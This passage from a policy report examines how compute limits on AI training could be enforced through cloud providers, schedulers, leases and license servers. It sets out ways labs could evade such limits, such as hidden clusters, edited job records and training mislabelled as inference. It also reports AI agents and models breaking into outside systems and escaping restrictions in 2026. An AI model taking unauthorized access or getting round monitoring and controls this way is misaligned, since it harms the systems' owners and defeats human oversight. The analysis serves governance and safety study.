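The method depends on identity checks as much as on calculations because it adds up jobs by customer. Two companies with a hidden common owner would be counted as two customers with smaller totals. Providers would also have to use the same identifier for the same customer, or the central body could not match their reports.

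The exception is parallel training whose parts hardly communicate. The GPUs in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly, but with newer methods they do so far less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500, but these used 32 GPUs and models of up to a billion parameters. They argue that even a thousandth of the usual traffic for a leading model would be large and regular enough to notice.

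*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a less confident assessment. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by sites that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that such methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. It also predicts that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist assume that they do, so much of the disagreement is about whether governments can get competing companies in different countries to share their records.

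Even perfect pooling would cover only participating providers. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. If developers learn to train across many small, unmonitored clusters, regulators would have to monitor smaller clusters or limit the memory an unmonitored cluster may have.

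### Legal duties and their status

The law currently makes little use of what cloud providers can limit and record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the training thresholds of the EU, the US and the UK, and lists only the EU's as a binding rule in force. The US order is no longer in effect, and the UK's approach is not statutory. None of the three places any duty on inference, however much computing it uses.

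The EU's AI Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to estimate their own training compute and notify the European Commission if a model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company's billing records supply every figure in the Commission's formula except utilization, since anyone who knows the type of GPU can look up its peak rate. The records could therefore provide a good check on a developer's estimate.

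While it was in force, US **Executive Order 14110** required cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. American developers reported their own runs, and Heim and colleagues found no method in the order for checking those reports. They proposed extending identity checks to domestic customers who rent computing power on this scale.

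In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report large training runs by those customers. Critics said the broad identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, while harming privacy and making American clouds less competitive. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later, so the proposal created no duties under that order. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, from January 2021, which the revocation left in place.

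As proposed, the rule would also have let the government order a provider to restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. But Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

**Remote access to controlled chips.** US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 to bring such rentals under export controls. The bill didn't become law, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025. Ansari notes that the chip controls themselves don't let the government stop restricted companies from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud.

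**Export-license conditions.** The US government can also impose conditions on a foreign data center when it approves a shipment of chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that gives selected data centers advance approval in return for regular reports and inspections. These conditions bind the operator directly, and one that breaks them risks losing access to more chips. An approval could require the operator to check its customers' identities and keep usage records, even in a country whose own laws don't require this.

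## Bare-metal GPU leases and schedulers run by the customer

A lab that leases bare-metal servers can install its own scheduler on them. The provider still owns the chips, knows how many the lab has and can normally switch them off, but it no longer sees the lab's jobs. OpenAI leases servers on these terms from CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, under a contract that restricts when CoreWeave may cut off OpenAI's access.

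### From power-on to wipe

NVIDIA publishes open-source software called the NCX Infra Controller (NICo), which providers can use to prepare bare-metal servers and recycle them between tenants. NVIDIA's *Overview* of NICo and CoreWeave's documentation describe much the same cycle:

1. **Provisioning.** The provider's staff install the server, which starts up under the provider's control. At CoreWeave, it first joins an internal management cluster and receives a boot image and network settings.
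2. **Firmware check.** The provider updates the server's firmware and tests the hardware. CoreWeave also verifies the cabling.
3. **Network assignment.** The provider connects the server to the tenant's other servers and isolates it from everyone else's. NICo does this on Ethernet, through a BlueField card in each server, and on InfiniBand, a fast network that carries data between GPUs in different servers. It can also divide up the NVLink connections within a rack.
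4. **Handover.** NICo blocks access from the server to its own management processor, the BMC. The tenant gets root access, meaning full administrator control of the operating system, and has to maintain that system itself. NICo doesn't set up Slurm or Kubernetes.
5. **Operation.** The provider monitors the hardware from outside the operating system, repairs faults and can turn the server on or off.
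6. **Return and wipe.** The provider erases the drives and should also restore the firmware before the next lease.

Restoring the firmware matters because bare-metal customers can modify it, as Oracle acknowledges, and a malicious customer could leave harmful code for the next one. In 2019 Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, found that a change to a BMC's firmware on IBM's bare-metal cloud could survive the cleaning between customers. The weakness arises when a provider doesn't rewrite that firmware, according to Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI*. Oracle wipes and reinstalls all server firmware before each new tenancy, using a protected hardware component dedicated to that task, according to its *Secure Compute*.

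For enforcing a compute limit, locking the tenant out of the baseboard management controller (BMC) at handover matters more than wiping the firmware when the lease ends. The provider uses the BMC to read power use and switch servers off, so a tenant who took control of it could falsify the readings and block a shutdown. A wipe at the end of a five-year lease would come too late to prevent this. The lock can also fail. In 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in a widely used brand of BMC software that let attackers bypass its login remotely.

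A thorough wipe also destroys the job records if the lab kept its scheduler's database on the leased servers. A regulator who might want those records as evidence later would have to require the lab to keep a copy elsewhere.

### What the provider can still see

Compared with the provider data described earlier, a bare-metal lease mainly removes the detail about individual servers and jobs:

| Information | Available to the provider? |
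|---|---|
| Number and type of GPUs, length of the lease | Yes, from the contract and its own inventory |
| Power use | Yes, through the BMC or its own electrical equipment |
| Network traffic | Yes, the amount and the servers involved, at its own switches |
| Hardware health | Yes, including failed links and broken parts |
| Detailed GPU counters | Mostly only if the tenant installs an agent |
| Start, end and size of each job | No, although power and traffic may give clues |
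| Users and projects | No |

CoreWeave still checks the layout of the InfiniBand network and records dropped connections for servers outside its managed Kubernetes and Slurm services. It doesn't automatically remove the affected servers, though it might do so on a cluster it managed. CoreWeave can use these checks to see which servers are connected and whether the connections work, but not what the servers are computing.

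A contract can further limit what the provider sees. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, CoreWeave may compile statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization. They must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave also has no right to examine OpenAI's data for material covered by a particular law, though it may access data when a law or a binding government demand requires it.

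### A quota as large as the lease

A cloud quota applies when a customer requests more machines. A lab that leases a whole cluster for years makes that request once, and from then on its limit is the size of the lease. The lab's own scheduler controls how the leased GPUs are used, including how many train a model and how many run models for users.

OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave was for five years and nearly $12 billion, according to Fortune. CoreWeave (2025) said the capacity was for both training and services, so OpenAI can presumably move GPUs freely between the two. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for the agreed capacity even if they leave it idle. Invoices therefore show the capacity a customer reserved, and CoreWeave can calculate them without measuring actual use.

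Suppose the researcher's lab leases its 20,000 H100s for five years, or about 8.8 × 10^8 GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, the lab could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Using the peak FP8 rate, the provider can calculate an upper bound of 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP from the lease, so it can't rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP or even one sixty times larger. The provider could rule out a 10^26 FLOP run from the size of a five-year lease alone only if the lease covered no more than about 320 H100s.

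### When the provider runs the scheduler

Under a managed service, the provider sets up the scheduler and could apply a limit to each job. Google Cloud's *Slurm orchestration in Cluster Director* describes one such service, in which Google sets up the Slurm controller and customers submit jobs from separate login servers. Customers can change the Slurm settings on a list that Google supports, so a regulator would need to check whether any of them could weaken the limit.

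Google's service can also create machines when a job needs them and shut down GPU machines that have been idle for five minutes. When it does, even ordinary records of machine starts and stops roughly follow the jobs. Under a bare-metal lease, the lab keeps the same machines throughout, so the provider's records look the same whether the lab runs one large job or none.

Crusoe, a cloud company, keeps the program that manages Slurm inside its own control plane. Customers request changes through a fixed set of Kubernetes objects and don't edit Slurm's configuration file (O'Connor 2026, *Slurm on Crusoe Managed Kubernetes*). This lets Crusoe set a limit that customers can't simply delete. Customers have their own Kubernetes administrators, however, and a regulator would want to test whether those administrators could interfere with the Slurm controller directly.

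Even then, when O'Connor wrote in March 2026, Crusoe could not yet have used Slurm's built-in cap to enforce a total GPU-hour budget. The cap requires Slurm's accounting system, which Crusoe had not integrated but listed as possible future work. A managed scheduler makes the provider at least partly the operator, but someone still has to configure the limit.

### Who runs the scheduler in the largest leases

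OpenAI almost certainly runs the scheduler on the servers it leases from CoreWeave. Their May 2025 contract defines the service as bare-metal infrastructure and makes OpenAI solely responsible for the environment that it or someone acting for it deploys there. That environment would normally include the scheduler, but the public copy of the contract omits some passages, and the details of each order are in separate documents. In a later loan document, CoreWeave also refers to "bare metal compute services for OpenAI" under a March 2025 agreement.

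OpenAI has disclosed that it manages training jobs with Kubernetes, according to Lockwood's *System architecture*. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, a secondhand account, describes how OpenAI added GPUs from Google Cloud by keeping its Kubernetes control planes with its main provider and connecting Google's virtual and bare-metal servers to them as workers. Under this arrangement, OpenAI's API servers in the main provider's cloud would enforce a Kubernetes GPU quota on Google's chips, and Google would not see the requests those servers accepted or refused.

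Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as their user. It estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to about a million H100s. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, that many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. There appears to be no public information about who runs the scheduler there, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle could see or refuse an individual job.

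The same is true of Anthropic's multiyear deal with CoreWeave. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) describes the deal as worth billions of dollars, though the companies did not disclose its precise financial terms. Anthropic uses both Slurm and Kubernetes, but CoreWeave offers managed versions of each, so this doesn't show whether Anthropic runs the schedulers itself.

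The OpenAI contract also leaves CoreWeave few grounds for suspending service. It may do so for:

- unpaid bills
- maintenance that both companies have agreed
- events beyond its control
- a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it
- a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave

OpenAI can also request a suspension. If OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully, CoreWeave has no contractual right to terminate for that reason and can only seek compensation for claims that others bring against it.

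A law that capped OpenAI's training would therefore not by itself make CoreWeave stop the servers when OpenAI exceeded the cap. A regulator would also need the power to order CoreWeave to stop them. CoreWeave should already be able to do this through the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the provider broader rights to suspend service. CoreWeave may do so at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its systems, and it may also act on a government order. A compute rule that relied on such contracts without adding powers of its own would be easier to enforce against some labs than others.

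### Subleases and hidden users

A tenant that rents its servers to someone else can hide the final user from the provider. Both CoreWeave contracts forbid subleasing without permission, but OpenAI may let companies it controls use the servers and may use them to provide services to its own customers. CoreWeave would struggle to detect an unauthorized sublease, because the new user's account would exist only in the tenant's scheduler.

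The early plans for Abilene show how long an authorized chain of suppliers can become. According to an article carried by BeBeez, Crusoe was to build the site for Oracle, and Oracle would lease 200 megawatts of it to Microsoft, which would supply OpenAI. Microsoft was included because of its exclusivity contract with OpenAI, and the companies have reportedly since removed this extra step. Oracle may well have known that OpenAI would use the chips, but its invoices would have named Microsoft.

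A regulator who added up the leases in that chain would have counted the same chips twice, once for Microsoft and once for OpenAI. Providers could prevent this by reporting the chips' serial numbers, but they would have to keep the lists current. On its standard bare-metal service, for example, Oracle takes back a server that a customer leaves stopped for more than 48 hours, and the customer restarts on a different machine, according to Oracle's *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*.

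Serial numbers still wouldn't identify the final user. Each company in the chain would have to name its own customer to the regulator and require that customer to do the same.

### Reporting agents, network limits and lease thresholds

A provider could require its tenants to run a reporting agent, a small program that sends readings from each server. NVIDIA offers one as part of its Fleet Intelligence service, and its *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects, including GPU serial numbers, clock speeds, memory use and hardware errors. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used some of the same readings, so an agent might help a provider distinguish training from other work.

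The software should cost little compared with the cluster, although the lab would have to maintain another program on thousands of servers. Labs would probably object more strongly over confidentiality. NVIDIA's agent also reports network addresses and software versions, and the OpenAI contract restricts the statistics that CoreWeave may collect. The companies would have to change the contract, or a law would have to override it.

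The agent's main weakness is that a tenant with root access can remove it or change what it reports. A provider would notice if 100 of 2,500 servers stopped reporting, but would have more trouble noticing plausible false reports from all 2,500. NVIDIA's design principles for NICo include "The machine is untrustworthy" and require all monitoring to take place outside the machine. An agent is useful with a cooperative tenant, but on bare metal it can't be the main evidence against a lab that wants to cheat.

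Limits in network hardware are harder to remove. CoreWeave's *Nimbus* describes software that runs on a BlueField card in each server and controls which private networks the server can join. A provider could combine this kind of software with NICo's controls over InfiniBand and NVLink to split up a training cluster on hardware already in use, without waiting for NVIDIA's newer ASTRA design.

The provider could also slow the whole cluster by limiting the power its GPUs draw. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that sets these limits through the BMC. A power limit would reduce the lab's computing without revealing its jobs to the provider, but it would slow a chatbot as well as a training run. The reduction in FLOP would also depend on how efficiently the lab's code used the remaining power.

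Either measure would be expensive for the tenant, which is paying for full-speed GPUs on a fast shared network. A wrong setting could stop a legitimate run across the entire cluster. CoreWeave can't change the technical specifications in its agreement with OpenAI without OpenAI's written consent, so it would probably need that consent or a legal order before imposing such limits.

Network cards also raise a confidentiality problem. CoreWeave's cards can encrypt data for the server, but the card then receives that data unencrypted. A cautious lab could encrypt it on the server first, which would be somewhat slower. The tenant can't easily remove the limits enforced by the cards unless it gets administrator control of them. A customer spending billions of dollars might negotiate for that control, so a rule that relied on the cards would have to forbid it.

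A third remedy is to impose legal duties on leases above a set number of GPU-hours. Providers would have to report these leases, and tenants would have to register with a regulator, keep job records and accept inspections. A threshold of 1.4 × 10^7 GPU-hours on H100s, the strictest cap calculated earlier, would cover every lease large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The researcher's five-year lease is more than 60 times that size.

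This would add little work for providers, because they already know the size of each lease. Some tenants would face registration and inspections even though they only serve finished models or run scientific simulations. Competitors can also infer a company's plans from the size of its leases. CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to keep the existence and terms of their contract confidential, but they may disclose what the law requires. A regulator could address most of this concern by keeping the reports secret, and outsiders can already estimate the capacity of some large sites from satellite images.

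In this case the tenant has no agent to remove, but it could split its lease among several providers or subsidiaries. OpenAI's contract already lets companies that OpenAI controls place their own orders. The regulator would have to use the identity checks discussed earlier to find which company ultimately controls each tenant, then add up the leases of all the tenants under that company.

The lease threshold is the most dependable of these remedies to start with, because it relies on information that the provider already has and the tenant can't edit. A regulator could use it to see which labs are able to exceed a limit. The regulator would still need the job records to find out whether a lab has exceeded it, and on a bare-metal lease the lab's own staff keep those records.

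## Why an operator can lift its own software limits

A company that enforces a compute limit on itself with its own scheduler can lift that limit whenever it wants. It chooses which machines the scheduler manages, sets the cap and keeps the records, and it can change any of these. This is true whether a lab owns its data center or leases bare-metal servers and runs them itself.

A particular engineer may be unable to raise the cap, but the company as a whole can. Somebody there has to be able to repair servers, install security fixes and correct bad settings, and those rights are enough to remove a limit. They also let the operator violate each of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor: that the check always runs, that the party under the limit can't tamper with it, and that someone can verify it.

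### Machines outside the scheduler

A scheduler can check only the jobs on the machines it manages, which the operator chooses. Suppose the researcher's lab owns 20,000 H100s and has agreed to a cap on training. It puts 10,000 of them in a cluster whose records it shows to a verifier, and the other 10,000 in a second cluster with its own scheduler and database. The first cluster's records are accurate and complete, and the compute they list is well under the cap. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, the second cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in 292 days.

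A lab that bypasses its scheduler can install a second copy of Slurm or Kubernetes to manage thousands of GPUs, since both are free. The main drawbacks are some engineering time and a smaller cluster for each job.

If the lab leased its machines, the provider would have its own list of them, and a verifier could compare that list with the lab's. But as Ansari notes, providers' records don't cover computers a company keeps on its own premises. A verifier would have to count those chips by some other means, such as purchase records or an inspection of the building.

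Gaps in coverage can also arise when nobody wants them. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of AI models' behavior on the uses it considered riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or every other use in which a model could operate software tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. OpenAI wanted this control to work, and a verifier has less reason to expect full coverage from a control that the company would rather not have.

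### The cap, the code and the ledger

An operator can raise a compute cap, or change one of the Slurm settings that determine whether the cap has any effect. It can install a version of the scheduler that skips the check. Or it can leave the scheduler alone and edit the database after a run, so that 10^26 FLOP appears as a smaller number. Editing the database would be the most useful of these against a verifier who arrives after the run, when the records may be the only evidence left.

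A careless edit would leave contradictions. The servers' logs, the storage system and the lab's internal billing might still show the original job. The lab would have to alter those records too. This is laborious but possible, because its staff run all of these systems.

A lab can't bind itself to a compute limit by setting the cap and then deleting every administrator account, because it would still have the machines. It could start them from a fresh disk, install a new scheduler and continue training from the last checkpoint. To bind itself, the lab would need some part of the system that it can't replace.

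Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare ordinary software, which is easy to modify or replace, with firmware on devices that load only code signed by the manufacturer. The operator can't sign its own modified firmware because the manufacturer holds the signing key. But Petrie and Aarne also describe a physical attack that can make some chips accept unsigned code by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check.

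Amazon's Nitro cards don't restrain AWS in this way, because AWS signs their software itself.

### What an outsider can verify

Even if the lab adopted a scheduler simple enough for experts to prove correct, a verifier would not know whether the lab was running it. The verifier could ask the lab's administrators for a copy of the configuration or watch a screen while they type commands, but either way the evidence comes from machines that the lab controls. The lab could also run the approved version during a visit and another version the rest of the year.

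Attestation improves on this, because a record signed by hardware is much harder to fake than a screen display. Petrie and Aarne describe tools that extend the signed record to the code and data used for training. But a developer can still run other software that makes no such record. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that the tools can help verify how someone used the hardware but can't stop them from breaking a rule.

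Petrie and Aarne also describe a deception that requires no change to the scheduler. A developer with its own data center declares that it uses 80 percent of its computing for inference and 20 percent for training, when the whole site is actually training one model.

For the researcher's lab, with 20,000 H100s running for 146 days in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, the two versions look like this:

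| | GPUs used for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab declares | 4,000 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| What the lab does | 20,000 | 10^26 FLOP |

The lab could submit the run as five jobs of 4,000 GPUs each that exchange data over the network, and record four of them under a project for answering users' questions. Only the project names would be false. The scheduler would count every GPU-hour correctly, so a verifier who checked the total against the number of chips in the building would find no discrepancy.

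A cloud provider might notice this deception by monitoring which machines communicate with each other, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Large training runs usually need fast connections among all their machines, while servers that answer users' questions have little reason to exchange data constantly with thousands of others. But a developer that uses its own data center also controls the network switches and their records.

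Monitoring connections would not expose compute structuring over time. As Petrie and Aarne point out, a developer using this method claims that consecutive parts of one large run are unrelated. The lab could declare five 29-day runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, and start each later run from the model that the previous one produced.

Fixing one weakness does not fix the others. Even if nobody could alter the cap and the verifier could confirm the code, the lab could still keep half its machines out of the cluster. And if the scheduler managed every GPU in the building, the lab could still mislabel the jobs.

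### What each control guarantees, by party

The same controls work much better when the party under the limit is someone other than the operator.

| Party under the limit | Scheduler limits | Quotas on GPUs or machines | Off-host control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| User without administrator rights | Hold if the settings are right and users can't start programs outside the scheduler | Hold for GPUs used at one time, but don't cap total use | Controls which machines are on, but not what each user runs |
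| Tenant | Hold if the provider runs the scheduler; no guarantee if the tenant runs it | Hold at one provider, if it links all the tenant's accounts; no effect on machines already leased | Provider can stop or disconnect whole servers, even bare-metal ones |
| One rogue administrator | Little guarantee if that person has full rights, though colleagues may notice | Little guarantee, unless someone else controls the policy that protects the quota | At AWS, the design restricts how many machines one employee can affect |
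| Company that operates the cluster | None | None | None if the company also controls the off-host system |

A lab that runs its own scheduler on leased bare-metal servers belongs in two rows because it is both a tenant and the cluster's operator. It can run any job it likes, but the provider can still switch off the machines.

AI agents that submit jobs without administrator rights belong in the first row. If an agent uses the researcher's login, Slurm applies the researcher's limits to its jobs. An agent with administrator rights could change the limits, as a human administrator could. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, warn that agents need broad permissions to be useful and that system-level permissions put software limits within their reach. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system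 in pilot review* that outside researchers found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get past security restrictions and use all of their users' permissions. A lab that relied on its scheduler to limit agents would therefore have to be careful about letting administrators use agents.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training after security incidents. The pauses restricted which jobs could run and did not cap GPU-hours, but they are an example of limits that companies set, applied and lifted themselves.

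After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, its next major model.

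OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

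In three incidents during outside tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains that the company then paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of simulated tasks on which models train. When the post was published, both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software.

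No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that any of this training stopped. Anthropic announced its pause in its own post, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

The August posts would also be hard to check. Neither company said how many GPUs were involved or explained how it kept the paused jobs from running. OpenAI did not give the dates of its two-week pause, so even an outsider with the cluster's job records would not know which days to examine. Looking for an idle cluster wouldn't work either, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold.

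METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, according to The Straits Times. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and had access to some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. Both groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

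METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents as it stood on July 21 and earlier. They did not check the pauses, and they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards. Their unusually deep access gave the public some independent evidence about the monitoring system, but none about whether training had stopped.

None of these accounts suggests that either company broke its pause. Both had good reason to keep to it, since their models had broken into other organizations' systems and could do so again. OpenAI said the wider security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are fairly good evidence that a lab can stop selected training when its leaders want to, but much weaker evidence of what a lab would do under a legal cap its leaders opposed.

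The companies also decided when they had done enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents her view as support for the pause, but adds that there was no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time. Anthropic distinguishes a company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says "should be legible and verifiable".

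### Mistakes, separation of duties and witnesses

Internal limits are still useful, because most people who work on a cluster can't change its settings and many breaches would be accidents. For example, two teams might each spend what they believe is the lab's whole training budget, and a cap would stop the second team. Anthropic is building similar controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it now requires. Even a lab that intends to obey a compute limit would need such controls.

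A lab can restrain its administrators through separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. One engineer might propose a higher cap and another approve it, while a separate team keeps the job records. To disguise training as inference, the lab would then need the help or inattention of the training team, the administrators, the record keepers and whoever signs the declaration to the regulator.

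Both companies have taken steps in this direction for security reasons. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold customer data or its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI sends its most urgent monitoring alerts to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An alert about a forbidden training run would be harder to suppress if three teams received it.

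But all of these people work for the same company, whose executives can tell both engineers to approve a higher cap or give the job to someone who will. Reviews can also fail even when everyone wants them to work. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

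False records create risks for the company as well. A lab with no cap can pass a legal limit through neglect and later claim that nobody was counting, but once a cap is in place, somebody has to raise it or disguise the job. That person may leave messages and backups that show intent. Where the law punishes false declarations, that person and any colleagues who know have a reason to refuse or to go to the regulator.

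Petrie and Aarne think signed software records may be secure enough for domestic regulation. In their view, a sophisticated attacker with physical access could probably defeat the records, but a major effort to do so might be hard to hide. For the same reason, ordinary job records carry some weight, although they are easier to falsify.

How much this deters a lab depends on the size of the gain and the penalty. If its leaders weigh only the gain against the expected penalty, a breach is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. With a one-in-four chance of exposure, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter them. The gain from training a leading model could be enormous, and employees who own shares in the company would benefit too.

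An employee may also expose the run too late to stop it. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s takes less than five months. If an employee goes to the regulator in the seventh month, the regulator can take the lab to court, but the lab already has the model and may have copied it elsewhere. To guarantee the limit, the control would have to stop the job before it passed 10^26 FLOP, even if the lab's leaders wanted it to continue.

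Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to avoid being caught, from overt ones, who will break a rule openly. Evidence of tampering can discourage only covert adversaries. Under an international treaty, a lab might break a limit with its own government's approval. That government would then decide whether to prosecute the lab for falsifying its records or the employee who revealed the falsification.

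## Software license servers as a precedent

Software companies have long tried to limit the use of their products on machines that someone else administers. An engineering firm might buy 100 licenses for a design program and install it on 1,000 computers that the firm's own administrators control. A license server is supposed to allow only 100 copies to run at a time. The firm has much the same power over this server as a lab has over its own scheduler, but the software's publisher, an outside party, signs the limit and writes the code that checks it.

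Some proposals for AI chips borrow directly from software licensing. The US think tank CNAS (2024) suggested that data center AI chips should need a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and compared this to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software.

### From license file to return

FlexNet Publisher, from the company Revenera, is a common license server. According to Revenera's *License Server*, the publisher supplies a license file and a background program called a vendor daemon, which grants the licenses. A separate server manager directs requests to the right daemon. The customer runs all of this on its own computer, in these steps:

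1. The publisher sends the customer a license file. It identifies the server by a "hostid", such as the address of its network card, and lists the features the customer has bought. It normally also gives the number of copies, an expiry date and a digital signature.
2. The vendor daemon checks that the signature matches the file's contents and that the hostid matches the machine.
3. An engineer starts the design program. A library that the publisher has built into the program contacts the server and asks for a license.
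4. The vendor daemon compares the number of copies in use with the number in the file. If one is free, it grants the license, which is called a checkout.
5. The program and the daemon exchange short messages called heartbeats. If the program crashes, its heartbeats stop and the daemon can give the license to someone else. If the server goes silent, the program follows a rule that the publisher chose, such as warning the user or closing.
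6. When the engineer closes the program, it returns the license.

Like a Kubernetes quota, a concurrent-use license limits how many copies of a program can run at once, so a customer with a license for 100 copies can keep all 100 running all year. The publisher sets the total, and the customer can write an options file that determines which of its staff get the licenses. A regulator could similarly sign a limit on the number of GPUs and let the lab share them among its teams.

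An engineer who needs to work without a network connection can borrow a license. The server counts it as in use for an agreed period, and the program runs on the engineer's laptop until the period ends. Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide* describes how to return a license early and cap the hours it can be borrowed, but nobody can recall a license from a laptop that is offline. Similarly, if a regulator gave a cluster a 30-day offline license and then decided to revoke it, the decision would take effect only when the 30 days ran out.

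### The signature and the check

If the firm edits the license file to allow 1,000 copies instead of 100, the signature no longer matches and the vendor daemon rejects the file. To sign the edited file, the firm would need the publisher's private key, which the publisher keeps.

The check is separate code that runs on the customer's machines. Part of it is in the vendor daemon and part is in the licensed program. The *FLEXlm End User Manual*, written for an earlier version of FlexNet, describes the licensed program as linked with the library that requests the license. An administrator can replace either program. Emulated license servers and patched programs that skip the check both exist, and neither requires forging a signature.

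A signed compute limit would have the same weakness if the lab's own scheduler enforced it, because the lab could install a version that didn't check the limit. The signature would still help in a dispute over what the regulator had authorized.

Tying a license to a machine's identity makes it harder to copy the license to a second server, but how much harder depends on the identifier. The administrator of a virtual machine can usually choose its network address, while the keys in a TPM are much harder to copy. FlexNet supports both kinds of identifier. Even a TPM identifies only the machine that holds the license, so it does not stop an administrator from changing the program that requests the license.

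### NVIDIA's vGPU leases

NVIDIA licenses some uses of its GPUs in a similar way. Its vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Each virtual machine needs a license, which it requests over the network when it starts and returns when it shuts down. Customers can use NVIDIA's cloud license service or install a license server in their own data center.

The license is a lease, so the virtual machine has to renew it. In version 16 of the software, customers could set a lease of anything from 10 minutes to seven days, with one day as the default, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. A virtual machine without a license still starts at full speed, but it slows down later. The stages depend on the product:

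| Time since startup without a license | Graphics products, version 16 | vGPU for Compute, current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down | Computing falls to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | 3 frames per second; CUDA stops working | Computing stays at an idle level |

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for running general computation on GPUs, including AI training. NVIDIA's *Licensing*, which sets out the current terms for AI work, states that a virtual machine slowed for lack of a license returns to full speed as soon as it gets a valid one.

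NVIDIA is more lenient with a virtual machine that had a license and then lost contact with the server. By default, customers of the cloud service get seven days at full speed before the slowdown, and customers with their own server can change the period. This makes commercial sense, since these customers have paid and the fault may be NVIDIA's. Under a compute limit, however, a lab could deliberately block the connection. The 20-minute allowance also starts when the machine does, so a regulator would want a clock that kept running through restarts. Otherwise, a lab could use the same grace period repeatedly.

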